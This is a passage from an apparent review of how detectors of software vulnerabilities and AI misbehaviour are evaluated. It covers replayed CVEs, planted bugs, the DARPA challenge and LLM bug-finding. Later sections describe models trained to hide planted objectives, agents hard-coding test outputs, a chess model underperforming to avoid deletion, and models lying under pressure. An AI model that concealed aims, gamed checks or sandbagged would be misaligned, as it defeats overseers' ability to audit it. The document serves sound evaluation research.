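Combining analysers helped, partly because tools that did poorly alone caught some vulnerabilities that the others missed. Under the loosest rule, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool. It also flagged about 8,300 more of the 55,203 functions (15 percentage points), or roughly 240 for each additional vulnerability.

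Nobody knows how many of those 8,300 flags were false. Real programs contain unreported vulnerabilities, so Lipp and colleagues could not count flags that matched no known vulnerability as mistakes. They therefore reported the share of functions flagged instead of precision. Any replay on real software has this problem, since a list of known cases is not enough to identify false flags.

The low recall figures may also understate what the tools catch in ordinary use. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects, 77% of which used at least one static analyser. Bugs that developers fix because of an analyser's warnings rarely end up in a collection of reported failures. Replaying the remaining bugs therefore measures what the tool would add to existing practice, not its recall in ordinary use.

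### Dating when a fuzzer could have found a bug

A fuzzer runs a program on a stream of generated inputs and records the ones that cause errors. Google's fuzzer Syzbot has tested the Linux kernel continuously since 2017 and has reported more than 6,700 bugs. People often judge a fuzzer by how long each bug existed before the fuzzer found it. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian object in *SyzRetrospector* that this measure combines the time when the fuzzer could not have found the bug with the time when it could have but had not yet.

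Their tool separates the delays by restoring the kernel, the fuzzer's code, and the fuzzer's descriptions of system calls to their state on a past date. System calls are requests that programs make to the kernel, and the fuzzer generates its inputs from these descriptions. If the restored fuzzer triggers the bug, the tool tries an earlier date. Otherwise, it tries a later one. The search ends at the change that first made the bug findable.

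One memory leak, for instance, entered the kernel in August 2014 through the nilfs file system. Syzbot started running in 2017, but its developers did not add descriptions for nilfs until 20 September 2020. Syzbot found the leak 57 days later. Of the 695 bugs that Bursey and colleagues analysed, the fuzzer could not reach 40% for more than 258 days. Faster computers would not have shortened that part of the delay, because the fuzzer needed new descriptions or other changes to reach the bugs.

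To make 695 replays practical, the researchers relied on what was already known about each bug. They cut the system-call descriptions down to the 20 or so needed to trigger the bug and gave the fuzzer an input known to trigger it. With this help, the fuzzer reproduced most bugs within two minutes. In a pilot study of 20 bugs, by contrast, Syzbot had taken a median of 46 days to find a bug after it became findable. The dates therefore show when a discovery became possible, but not how likely it was.

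The researchers also skipped bugs that they could not reproduce in a reasonable time. The study included only bugs that Syzbot eventually found, so the results cannot show how many bugs it still cannot find. Bursey and colleagues suggest looking for those by checking whether vulnerabilities found by other means involve system calls that the fuzzer's descriptions do not cover.

### Labelled records of AI misbehaviour

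Researchers have also begun to collect labelled logs of AI agents, but many of these logs do not record past incidents. METR's MALT collection contains natural cases, in which agents misbehaved without being told to, and prompted cases, in which researchers instructed them to misbehave. METR reported AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 for monitors on this collection. Only the natural cases test whether a monitor would have caught a real failure. A prompted case is closer to a planted failure, because the researchers chose what the agent would do.

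*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic logs of coding agents. The paper lists 54 ways to cheat, largely from earlier studies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic logs in which an agent cheats in one or more of these ways, as well as harmless logs that resemble cheating, which are a harder test than unrelated harmless ones. Three software engineers reviewed the logs and accepted about 81% of them. The final set has 268 logs with cheating and 249 without. Doing well on TRACE is evidence that a detector can recognise new instances and variants of published types of cheating, but not that it can recognise new types.

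The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged each log alone and 63% when it compared logs in groups. Comparison probably helps because ordinary runs show the model what normal behaviour on similar work looks like. Detection improved as the share of harmless logs in a group rose, which is encouraging for real use, where most logs are harmless.

Deshpande and colleagues define the detection rate as macro F1, so neither percentage measures recall. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the cheating logs and one for the harmless logs, and each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On 517 logs with this mix, a detector could score 45% either by catching about 12% of the cheating with no false alarms or by catching all of it while flagging 89% of the harmless logs. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. The rise from 45% to 63% is an improvement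 in telling the two kinds of log apart, but it does not show what share of the cheating GPT-5.2 caught.

AutoMonitor-Bench avoids this ambiguity by reporting misses and false positives separately. It also pairs each example of misbehaviour with a harmless answer, which serves the same purpose as the fixed version of vulnerable code. A monitor that reacts to the request instead of the answer will flag both answers.

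### Hindsight in the setup

People who set up a replay already know what the failure was, and that knowledge can influence the result. They may adjust the detector until it catches the case, choose cases it already catches, or show it only the part of the system where the failure occurred.

Choosing favourable cases can have a large effect on results, as De Wachter and colleagues found with their own system. It uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious functions, which the small language model then ranks for reviewers. In their search of more than 4,000 projects, the model's ranking put 7.5 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities in the top ten as a random order would have. They call this an upper bound because they calculated it only on lists with a confirmed vulnerability. Reviewers had also read those lists in the model's order, so a vulnerability that the model ranked low was less likely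 to be reviewed and confirmed.

For a fairer test, the researchers drew 75 public vulnerabilities at random from projects where their search had found nothing. The vulnerable function ranked in the top 25 in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as in a random order. The two tests used different cut-offs, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but most of the apparent advantage disappeared when the test cases no longer depended on the system's own successes. The same search found 187 confirmed new vulnerabilities, so a detector can have low recall on known cases and still find many unreported ones.

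Restricting what the detector sees is harder to judge, because any real search has to divide a large system into pieces. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes finding a bug by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code can free a logged-in user's record and then keep using it, a fault known as use-after-free. Heelan then tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find the same bug, using two sizes of input.

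For the first test, Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, consisting of the code that handles a login request and the functions it calls, down to three levels. An automatic tool could prepare such an input for every type of request, so the method did not depend entirely on knowing the bug in advance. But Heelan chose three levels because the bug required three, and the prompt told o3 to look for use-after-free faults. o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs, reported no bug in 66, and produced 28 false reports. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

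Heelan then gave o3 the code for all types of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the bug once in 100 runs. At a success rate of 8%, an auditor would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. At 1%, it would take 299 runs, each on a larger input and likely to add false reports.

Among the reports from the larger test, Heelan noticed one describing a bug that was new to him. The code for logging off frees a user record while a second connection may still be using it. This is a variant of the known bug, with the same fault and the same record but a trigger that involves two connections at once. Heelan put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50, so the discovery also depended on a reader who knew the code well enough to recognise a correct report.

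### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access that had found vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. One was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, where a function copies data into a 128-byte space without checking that the data fits, even though the sender controls its length. The model also found a much subtler 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. To exploit it, an attacker has to make very large numbers wrap around so that two contradictory comparisons both succeed.

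In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small, cheap models, and all eight identified the overflow. Their answers on the OpenBSD bug ranged from a full explanation to a statement that the code was robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in finding vulnerabilities lies in the system around the model, not in the model itself. Fort founded AISLE, which runs its own bug-finding system and would benefit if customers agreed. Fort acknowledges that the models received only the relevant code, often with hints such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, and that their results are an upper bound on their performance in an unaided search.

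Semgrep replied that recognising a bug after someone has found it is far easier than discovering it. Its researchers gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each bug and then only the faulty function. Semgrep concluded that models do best when conventional analysis first selects the code for them. It too has a commercial interest, since it sells code-scanning software.

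In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a stricter test at University College London. They gave three models the affected files for six bugs linked to Mythos, with three attempts per bug. An answer counted only if it correctly identified the location, the cause, what an attacker would have to do, and a plausible effect. They graded by hand because keyword matching could not reliably distinguish the target bug from other findings in the same file.

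Fort later built a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. It asks a model to write a security briefing on a file, search the file for bugs, and then re-examine each finding. The table compares results on the FreeBSD bug.

| Test | Code shown | Found in the vulnerable version | Reported in the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, plain prompt | One function | 20 of 20 runs, seven models | 13 of 19 runs |
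| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | One function | 16 of 16 attempts | Not tested |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Whole file | 2 of 16 attempts | Not tested |
| David and Gervais | Both affected files | 4 of 9 attempts, three models | Not tested |
| Fort, scanner | Whole file | 13 of 18 runs, six models | 1 of 18 runs |

Fort added the test on fixed code after a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in it. Most of the others did too, usually arguing that the length could be negative, which its data type rules out. The perfect score on the vulnerable function is therefore weak evidence that these models understood it.

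Semgrep's two rows show how much the choice of code can matter. With the same bug and the same two models, success went from 2 attempts in 16 to all 16 when the researchers removed the rest of the file.

The scanner's results support part of Fort's argument, because much smaller models found the bug in the whole file most of the time and rarely reported it in the fixed version. But Fort built the scanner after the bug was public and wrote its prompts for memory errors in C, the class this bug belongs to. The last column counts only reports of this bug, so it does not show how many other false alarms the scanner raised in the file.

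The FreeBSD bug is also a favourable example. David and Gervais call it the most direct memory error of their six. Their three models identified the correct bug in six of 54 attempts, four times on this bug and twice on one in the video software FFmpeg. All 36 attempts on the other four bugs failed, including nine on the OpenBSD bug. The models usually reported something else in the file that looked plausible. The models tested date from before May 2026, and one may be older than its label, because the paper lists "Claude Opus 4.7" under an identifier dated May 2025.

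Fort's choice of examples has the same weakness. For a second test of the scanner, Fort considered vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier in the encryption library OpenSSL and presented the one that the models detected most reliably. Fort acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's other discoveries.

A comparison of costs needs to include the runs that failed. According to Anthropic, the run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs that together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Giving a small model the function that contains the bug leaves the cost of the search out of the comparison, because Mythos had already done the search.

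Fort answered this objection by running the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own checks, and closer review of the 30 to 40 ranked highest found several bugs to report. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected code confirmed one of them, and the security team began investigating another. Fort's experiments with the scanner cost less than $100 in total model fees. The kernel scan gives better evidence than the original test did that cheap models can find unreported bugs, but it does not show that they would have found most of what Mythos found. Showing that would require running the scanner on the old code for every Mythos discovery and publishing all the misses.

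### Why a method that could have found a bug did not

When a new technique finds a vulnerability, somebody almost always claims that an existing technique could have found it. In *If it could have, why didn't it?*, Gaynor asks why the existing technique had not already done so, and distinguishes several versions of the claim. The strongest is that a particular tool, run on the program as it stood, reports this exact bug. A weaker one is that existing tools find similar bugs and somebody could extend them to find this one. The weakest is that somebody could in principle write an analysis that would catch it. A replay can establish the strongest version if the researchers leave the tool as it was before the discovery.

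Even then, Gaynor's question has more than one possible answer. Syzbot missed the nilfs leak for three years because it lacked the descriptions it needed. In Heelan's larger test, o3 could find the login bug, but a reader would have had to sort through many false reports to notice it. A method may also have worked, but nobody had applied it to the right code. Fort describes the confirmed FreeBSD bug as a missing fix from 2017 for a problem that Coverity, a static analyser, had identified. Conventional analysis had evidently found the problem years earlier, but the fix had not reached this code.

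The question is therefore more useful for revealing a missing explanation than for proving that a method does not work. It also leaves out bugs that a method caught early enough for developers to fix, since nobody later announces them as discoveries.

Gaynor considers new vulnerabilities far more persuasive than rediscovered ones. That is right for the claim that a detector can find something new, but new discoveries don't show how many vulnerabilities it missed. De Wachter and colleagues confirmed 187 vulnerabilities across 4,000 projects, but that count doesn't show how many others their system overlooked there. Their replay of 75 public vulnerabilities at least shows that most such functions do not reach the top 25, mainly because the system's fixed rules do not select them for the model to rank.

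### Regressions, blind spots and comparisons

Replay is most useful for questions that do not depend on unreported failures, such as whether a changed detector still catches the old cases. The developers' familiarity with those cases does no harm here. Cui and colleagues gathered 350 past errors of three Java analysers, of which 80 were missed faults and the rest were false alarms. Each error has a confirmed fix and at least one short program that triggers it, so it can serve as a permanent test for later versions.

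Misses also show which kinds of failure a detector tends to overlook. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, 19 of the 192 vulnerabilities belonged to two classes, one covering errors such as endless loops and the other failures to check input. When the researchers required a warning of the right class, the six analysers together found two of the 19. Fewer tools had rules for these classes than for any others, so the misses pointed to a gap that developers could fix.

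Studying known misses can also help researchers find new ones. Cui and colleagues traced about 29% of the 350 errors to features of the Java language or its libraries that the analysers did not handle properly. They used such patterns to design a form of metamorphic testing, which alters a program in ways that should have a predictable effect on the analyser's verdict, then checks for that effect. The tests exposed 14 more errors, 12 of which were missed faults. The analysers' developers had confirmed 11 of the 14 by publication. However, the replayed cases did not measure how many faults the analysers were missing.

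Comparing detectors fairly requires the same cases, the same matching rule and a similar number of flags. Flawfinder, which mostly searches for calls to risky functions, found more vulnerabilities than the more sophisticated Infer under all four of Lipp and colleagues' matching rules, while flagging about as many functions. CodeQL found about as many vulnerabilities as Flawfinder under two of the rules, but the share of functions it flagged was 11 percentage points higher.

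The number of separate failures also matters. In David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5 made five correct identifications and the model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 made one. All six identifications were of the same two bugs, so a different choice of bugs could easily have changed the ranking.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a tool that does not finish. After more than two weeks of running and several retries, CodeQL had produced no results for Binutils, a set of programs containing 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities. Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 as misses. That is the right score for someone who needs the tool to work on Binutils, but it understates how well CodeQL's rules recognise vulnerabilities in code it can process.

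## Planting failures whose answer is known

Researchers who replay old bugs do not know how many others the same program contains. If they plant bugs themselves, they have a complete list of the planted ones and can count how many a detector finds. They can also plant as many as a test needs, and write new bugs that no language model saw in training.

Planted bugs can also help estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. They take the place of the marked animals in the Lincoln-Petersen formula. If a detector finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, the estimate is 40 × 100 / 80 = 50 real bugs, ten of them not yet found. Planting removes the bias of testing only on bugs somebody had already noticed. But the estimate is right only if the planted bugs are as easy to find as the real ones, which depends on how people plant them.

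### How Bug-Injector plants a bug

Kashyap and colleagues used a system called Bug-Injector to plant their bugs in grep and nginx. It starts from a host program, a set of tests that run it, and bug templates. A template contains a few lines of faulty code and the preconditions under which that code goes wrong. One template copies some bytes to a memory address, and its preconditions are that the address is null and that the number of bytes is greater than one. The system then works in four steps:

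1. It adds code to the host program that records the values of variables at every statement, and runs the tests.
2. It searches these records for a point where existing variables met the preconditions. In grep, it found one where the pointer `lastout` was null and the number `out_byte` was greater than one.
3. It inserts the faulty code at that point, using those variables.
4. It runs the altered program on the test input that led there, and keeps the bug only if the preconditions still hold.

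Each altered program therefore comes with a planted bug and an input that reaches it. The last step confirms that the preconditions are met but not that the bug causes damage, so a badly written template could still produce a harmless "bug".

Kashyap and colleagues also require the planting method to be independent of the detectors under test. An earlier system, EvilCoder, used static analysis to choose where to put bugs. It could place them only where static analysis can follow the program, so a static analyser with the same limits would score too high. Bug-Injector avoids this by using values recorded while the program runs. But because it picks at random from the recorded points, it is biased toward code that the tests run frequently, and it puts no bugs in code that they never run.

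The resulting benchmark had 591 altered programs, all derived from only 16 templates, so they are far from independent. The Clang Static Analyzer's faster mode found 72% of the bugs, its slower and supposedly deeper mode found 64%, and Infer found 46%. At least one of the two tools could detect each template's bug in its original short example, which makes the misses informative for developers. Infer, for instance, reported nothing in functions that contained a certain form of declaration.

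### Bugs with an artificial trigger

LAVA, a 2016 system, plants bugs suited to testing fuzzers. It finds input bytes that the program reads but barely uses, and adds code to store them. Elsewhere in the program, it adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular number. Ordinary inputs almost never contain that number, so the program behaves normally until a fuzzer generates an input that does.

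Kashyap and colleagues ran both static analysers on 69 versions of a program called file, each with one LAVA bug. Neither analyser found any of the bugs. The Clang analyser issued warnings at 11 of the planted locations, but all of those warnings concerned other problems.

Fuzzers can easily find this kind of bug, which triggers when part of the input matches a particular number. The number appears in the program's code, so a fuzzer can collect such constants into a dictionary and try them as inputs. It can also split the comparison into smaller ones and guess the number piece by piece. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that LAVA's developers showed that fairly simple techniques find all the bugs in LAVA-M, a popular set of four programs with planted bugs.

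*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested whether success on planted bugs carries over to real ones. Eight fuzzers ran on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained 50 real, publicly reported vulnerabilities in total, and no fuzzer found any of them. The likely reason is that the planted bugs lay close to the main path, the code that ordinary inputs run. LAVA can plant a working bug only in code that one of its inputs already reaches, which rules out the remote code where many real bugs are. Newer versions of LAVA use triggers that are harder to satisfy, such as an equation involving three separate parts of the input, but their bugs were still much easier to find than the real ones.

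This experiment could not show whether the best fuzzer on planted bugs is also the best on real bugs, because all eight scored zero on the real ones. *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) reports that the fuzzer QSYM found 82 times as many of LAVA-M's planted bugs as AFL, an older and simpler fuzzer, but its figure for QSYM on the real bugs in a Google test suite is only 26%. QSYM's 82-fold lead on planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to the size of any lead on real ones.

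A more cautious use of planted bugs is to draw conclusions from the ones a detector misses. Software testers have long judged a set of tests by making small faulty changes to a program, called mutations, and checking whether the tests detect them. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* that tests that miss the mutations should also miss real bugs. This inference is sensible when the planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, as LAVA's are for fuzzers, but not when they are stranger than real bugs. For example, two analysers that developers use to find real faults scored zero on LAVA.

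### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test on planted bugs was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In its final in August 2025, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in real open-source software, with no human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), and they also found 18 real ones. DARPA first gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70, so some accounts put the share found at 77%. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities, and DARPA (2024) reported one real bug, in the database program SQLite3.

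The 86% is for all seven systems combined, because a vulnerability counted as found if any one of them found it. Anyone running a single system should expect a lower percentage.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined how hard the planted vulnerabilities were to find. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, based on old vulnerabilities, and added a few real ones that came up during preparation. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on each under ideal conditions and found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to follow stricter formats. The organisers deliberately made many of the C vulnerabilities easy to find because they wanted to test repair and the sorting of duplicates.

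The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed. In 15 of these 22 cases, the organisers had given the systems a recent code change containing the planted vulnerability, a hint that a detector searching a whole project would not have.

Several systems also missed vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing could find, usually for mundane reasons. The compiled files for the network tool Wireshark took up about a terabyte and filled some systems' disks. One planted bug crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded correct answers. Five bugs in a single function differed only in their line numbers, and some systems merged them as duplicates. The teams might never have learned of these misses without a list of planted bugs.

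The systems also found real vulnerabilities, but the total number in the code is unknown. DARPA counted 18 of these discoveries, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. Either count shows that such systems can find vulnerabilities nobody had planted or reported. Error seeding can be used to estimate the total. With DARPA's figures, the formula gives 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real vulnerabilities, which would leave only three undiscovered in what DARPA describes as 54 million lines of code. That is hard to believe, and the planted vulnerabilities were probably much easier to find than the real ones that remained. The 86% therefore cannot be used as an estimate of recall on real vulnerabilities.

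### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers can plant a failure in an AI model by training it to have a certain habit or aim. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one team trained a faulty model and four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, rather than just 47 separate habits. Because the model readily revealed this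 aim, they also trained it to hide it.

The auditing teams knew something was wrong but not what. After a period of open investigation, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the training data.

The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The winning teams had found the documents used to plant the fault. Anthropic then found that a simple search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI systems turned up those documents just as well. Anthropic acknowledges that when a fault arises by accident, there may be no small set of documents that explains it. It also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four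 teams.

The game had no healthy model for comparison, so it gave no false positive rate.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. A bias towards Russia's interests, for example, appears only in policy discussions.

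Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that had the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. One method only gave them examples of discreet answers, while a stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining these methods gave four models per behaviour, 56 in total. The researchers report that before the training to stop confessions, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

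The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and then had to make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
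| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools take the model out of its usual role. One is raw text completion, where the model continues a piece of text with no chat format around it. Another has the model write what a user might say next, and the third has it continue an answer whose opening words the agent has supplied. When the agent operated these tools unaided, its success rate stayed at about 35%. The rate improved when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

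An effective tool was not enough, partly because the agent often failed to use it. In two thirds of the audits that offered unaided text completion, the agent never tried it. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity, misled the agent by making models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly one third as often as agents without them. Agents also sometimes misinterpreted the right evidence. Petri's summaries described one model becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but agents mistook this for ordinary flattery.

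Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the latter group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper succeeded in about 85% of audits of document-trained models but averaged 58% overall, which implies a rate of about 31% on the rest.

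The tool may do well on document-trained models because they learned by predicting documents about their own fault, and completing text can lead them to write more of the same. Similarly, when a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers was asked to write a user's message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. These tools benefit from traces that planting leaves behind, as does a fuzzer that collects LAVA's constants. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerge more diffusely, and they recommend testing tools on models made in several ways.

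The scoring also affects the rates. The agent is not penalised for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the results include no false positive rate. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the one in their main example of an interpretability tool succeeding. In that example, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one of 16 audits to eight.

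### Planting an opportunity to cheat

Researchers who study cheating can plant a loophole in a task, rather than the cheating itself, and see whether an agent uses it. Such a task, called a hack-verifiable environment, includes a check that records any use of the loophole. For example, the designers might tell the agent not to open a folder containing the answers, and log every attempt to read them. If no honest solution requires opening the folder, every logged attempt is a violation, and nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning or rely on a judge to identify it.

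The check misses other ways of cheating. Suppose it records violations in six of 100 runs, and in four of the others the agent hard-codes the outputs that the tests expect. The measured rate is 6%, but the true rate is 10%. The designers can conclude only that the agent cheated in at least 6% of runs. This minimum applies only to their environment, because an agent may cheat more often when a loophole is conspicuous than it would in ordinary work.

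Unrecorded cheating also lowers the measured precision of log judges, as unreported bugs do in replays on real software. If a judge flags five of the six recorded violations and three of the four hard-coded runs, all eight flags are correct, but scoring by the check alone counts only five of them and gives a precision of 63%.

ImpossibleBench covers more methods of cheating by making the tests contradict the written task. An agent that passes them must have violated its instructions, whatever method it used. This design still misses agents that try to cheat and fail, and it works only on tasks that have no honest solution.

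### Whether planted deception is real deception

Researchers can tell from a log that an agent opened a forbidden file, but not that a model meant to mislead someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lacked such examples, and that artificial ones may not be adequate replacements.

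Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be responding to the name. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the circumstances, especially what the victim seems to believe, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

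Other examples may be fiction. MASK, an honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model plays a guard who has to tell the US president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but included descriptions of the guard's posture and voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may have been playing a role, like an actor on stage, without deceiving anyone.

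A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting would solve these problems, but concluded that it mostly moves them to the planting step. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does without necessarily giving it any intention. Training on invented documents can implant a belief, but it does not always work, so researchers have to check for the belief as they would for any other. If they then train the model to hide the belief, asking the model about it no longer reveals whether the planting succeeded. AuditBench partly avoids this problem by checking that its models still show their planted behaviours in test scenarios. Because this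 check tests only behaviour, it supports the label "flatters users" but not a label such as "intends to deceive".

Some models write out a plan to deceive in their reasoning, which makes labelling much easier. But a detector tested only on those cases may just be recognising the written plan, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing one.

In a published reply, a researcher who works on lie detection agreed that these difficulties are serious but defended a narrower target, statements that a model believes to be false. The researcher argued that experiments can establish what a model believes about many plain facts, and that catching it in a falsehood is valuable whatever its motive. Cooney and colleagues define lies this way, as does the benchmark Liars' Bench. Smith and colleagues had thought this option promising but noted that it also depends on knowing what the model believes.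 A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know that its answer is false, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The narrower target is therefore most useful for simple facts on which a model's answers stay consistent across many settings.

Another reply questioned the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver. A human actor has a character of their own underneath the role, but a language model's usual assistant persona may be only the most likely of many roles it can play. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop a deceptive role once the stakes became real. This is a better question in practice, but testing it requires a scenario that the model takes to be real, and many of the MASK prompts don't provide one.

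Smith and colleagues object that researchers had no way to test whether detectors trained on simple lies would work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. Anthropic's model with the hidden objective is closer than most to a suitable test case, because it exploited five errors it had never practised on, which is evidence of an aim rather than a set of reflexes. However, its researchers had trained it directly to conceal that aim, so the concealment could still be a reflex.

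## Withholding types, sources and dates

Researchers can simulate the discovery of a new failure by keeping some known failures out of a detector's design and training, then measuring how well the detector does on them. This held-out test needs no planted failures, and its labels are as reliable as the original reports. How much it reveals about undiscovered failures depends on which cases the researchers hold back.

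### Four ways to divide a list of cases

A team might have 600 confirmed logs of agents cheating, gathered from three benchmarks over two years. Some agents copied the developers' fix from the stored history, some edited the tests, and others hard-coded the tests' expected outputs.

The most common method is to hold back a random share, say 120 of 600 logs. These involve the same benchmarks, agents and tricks as the 480 training logs, so the test measures how well the detector recognises new instances of familiar cheating.

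If the team instead holds back every log from one benchmark, the detector must handle unfamiliar tasks, log layouts and labelling habits, though the tricks may be familiar. This simulates a new instance in a new place, and sometimes a new variant.

Holding back every log in which an agent edited the tests comes closest to imitating a new type of failure. But if the training logs include agents that edited the script that totals the test results, editing the tests is arguably only a variant of a known type.

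The team can also train on the first year's logs and test on the second year's. The later logs contain the same mix of old, altered and new tricks that a detector deployed that year would have faced. But if agents did nothing new in the second year, this split doesn't test the detector on new types.

However the data is split, the test covers only the differences that the split creates. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about others, such as science. Its AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer. But every prompt that asked for a lie used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe may have learned only to recognise the template, as the paper acknowledges. A stricter test would withhold the format of the lies as well as their subject.

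### Training on half the types of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, withheld whole types of lie. They built 12 settings that lead openly available language models to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Their basic method was to ask a question neutrally, record the answer as the model's belief, and then ask again under pressure. They treated a second answer that contradicted the first as a candidate lie.

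The settings vary widely. In one, a chess-playing model learns that its developers will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200. It picks a poor move and stands by it when asked to reconsider. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chooses a starred option that is wrong and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings test whether a model abandons its stated belief to agree with a user, or denies a fact while acting as someone's publicist.

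The researchers trained Gemma 3 models from Google to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. Each training set had about 5,000 examples. The researchers trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truthful answers.

On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the withheld types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether the conversation contained a lie. Testing only on the types used in training would have missed this gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor combining several types of lie in the training data closed the gap.

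### Why similar-looking lies transferred

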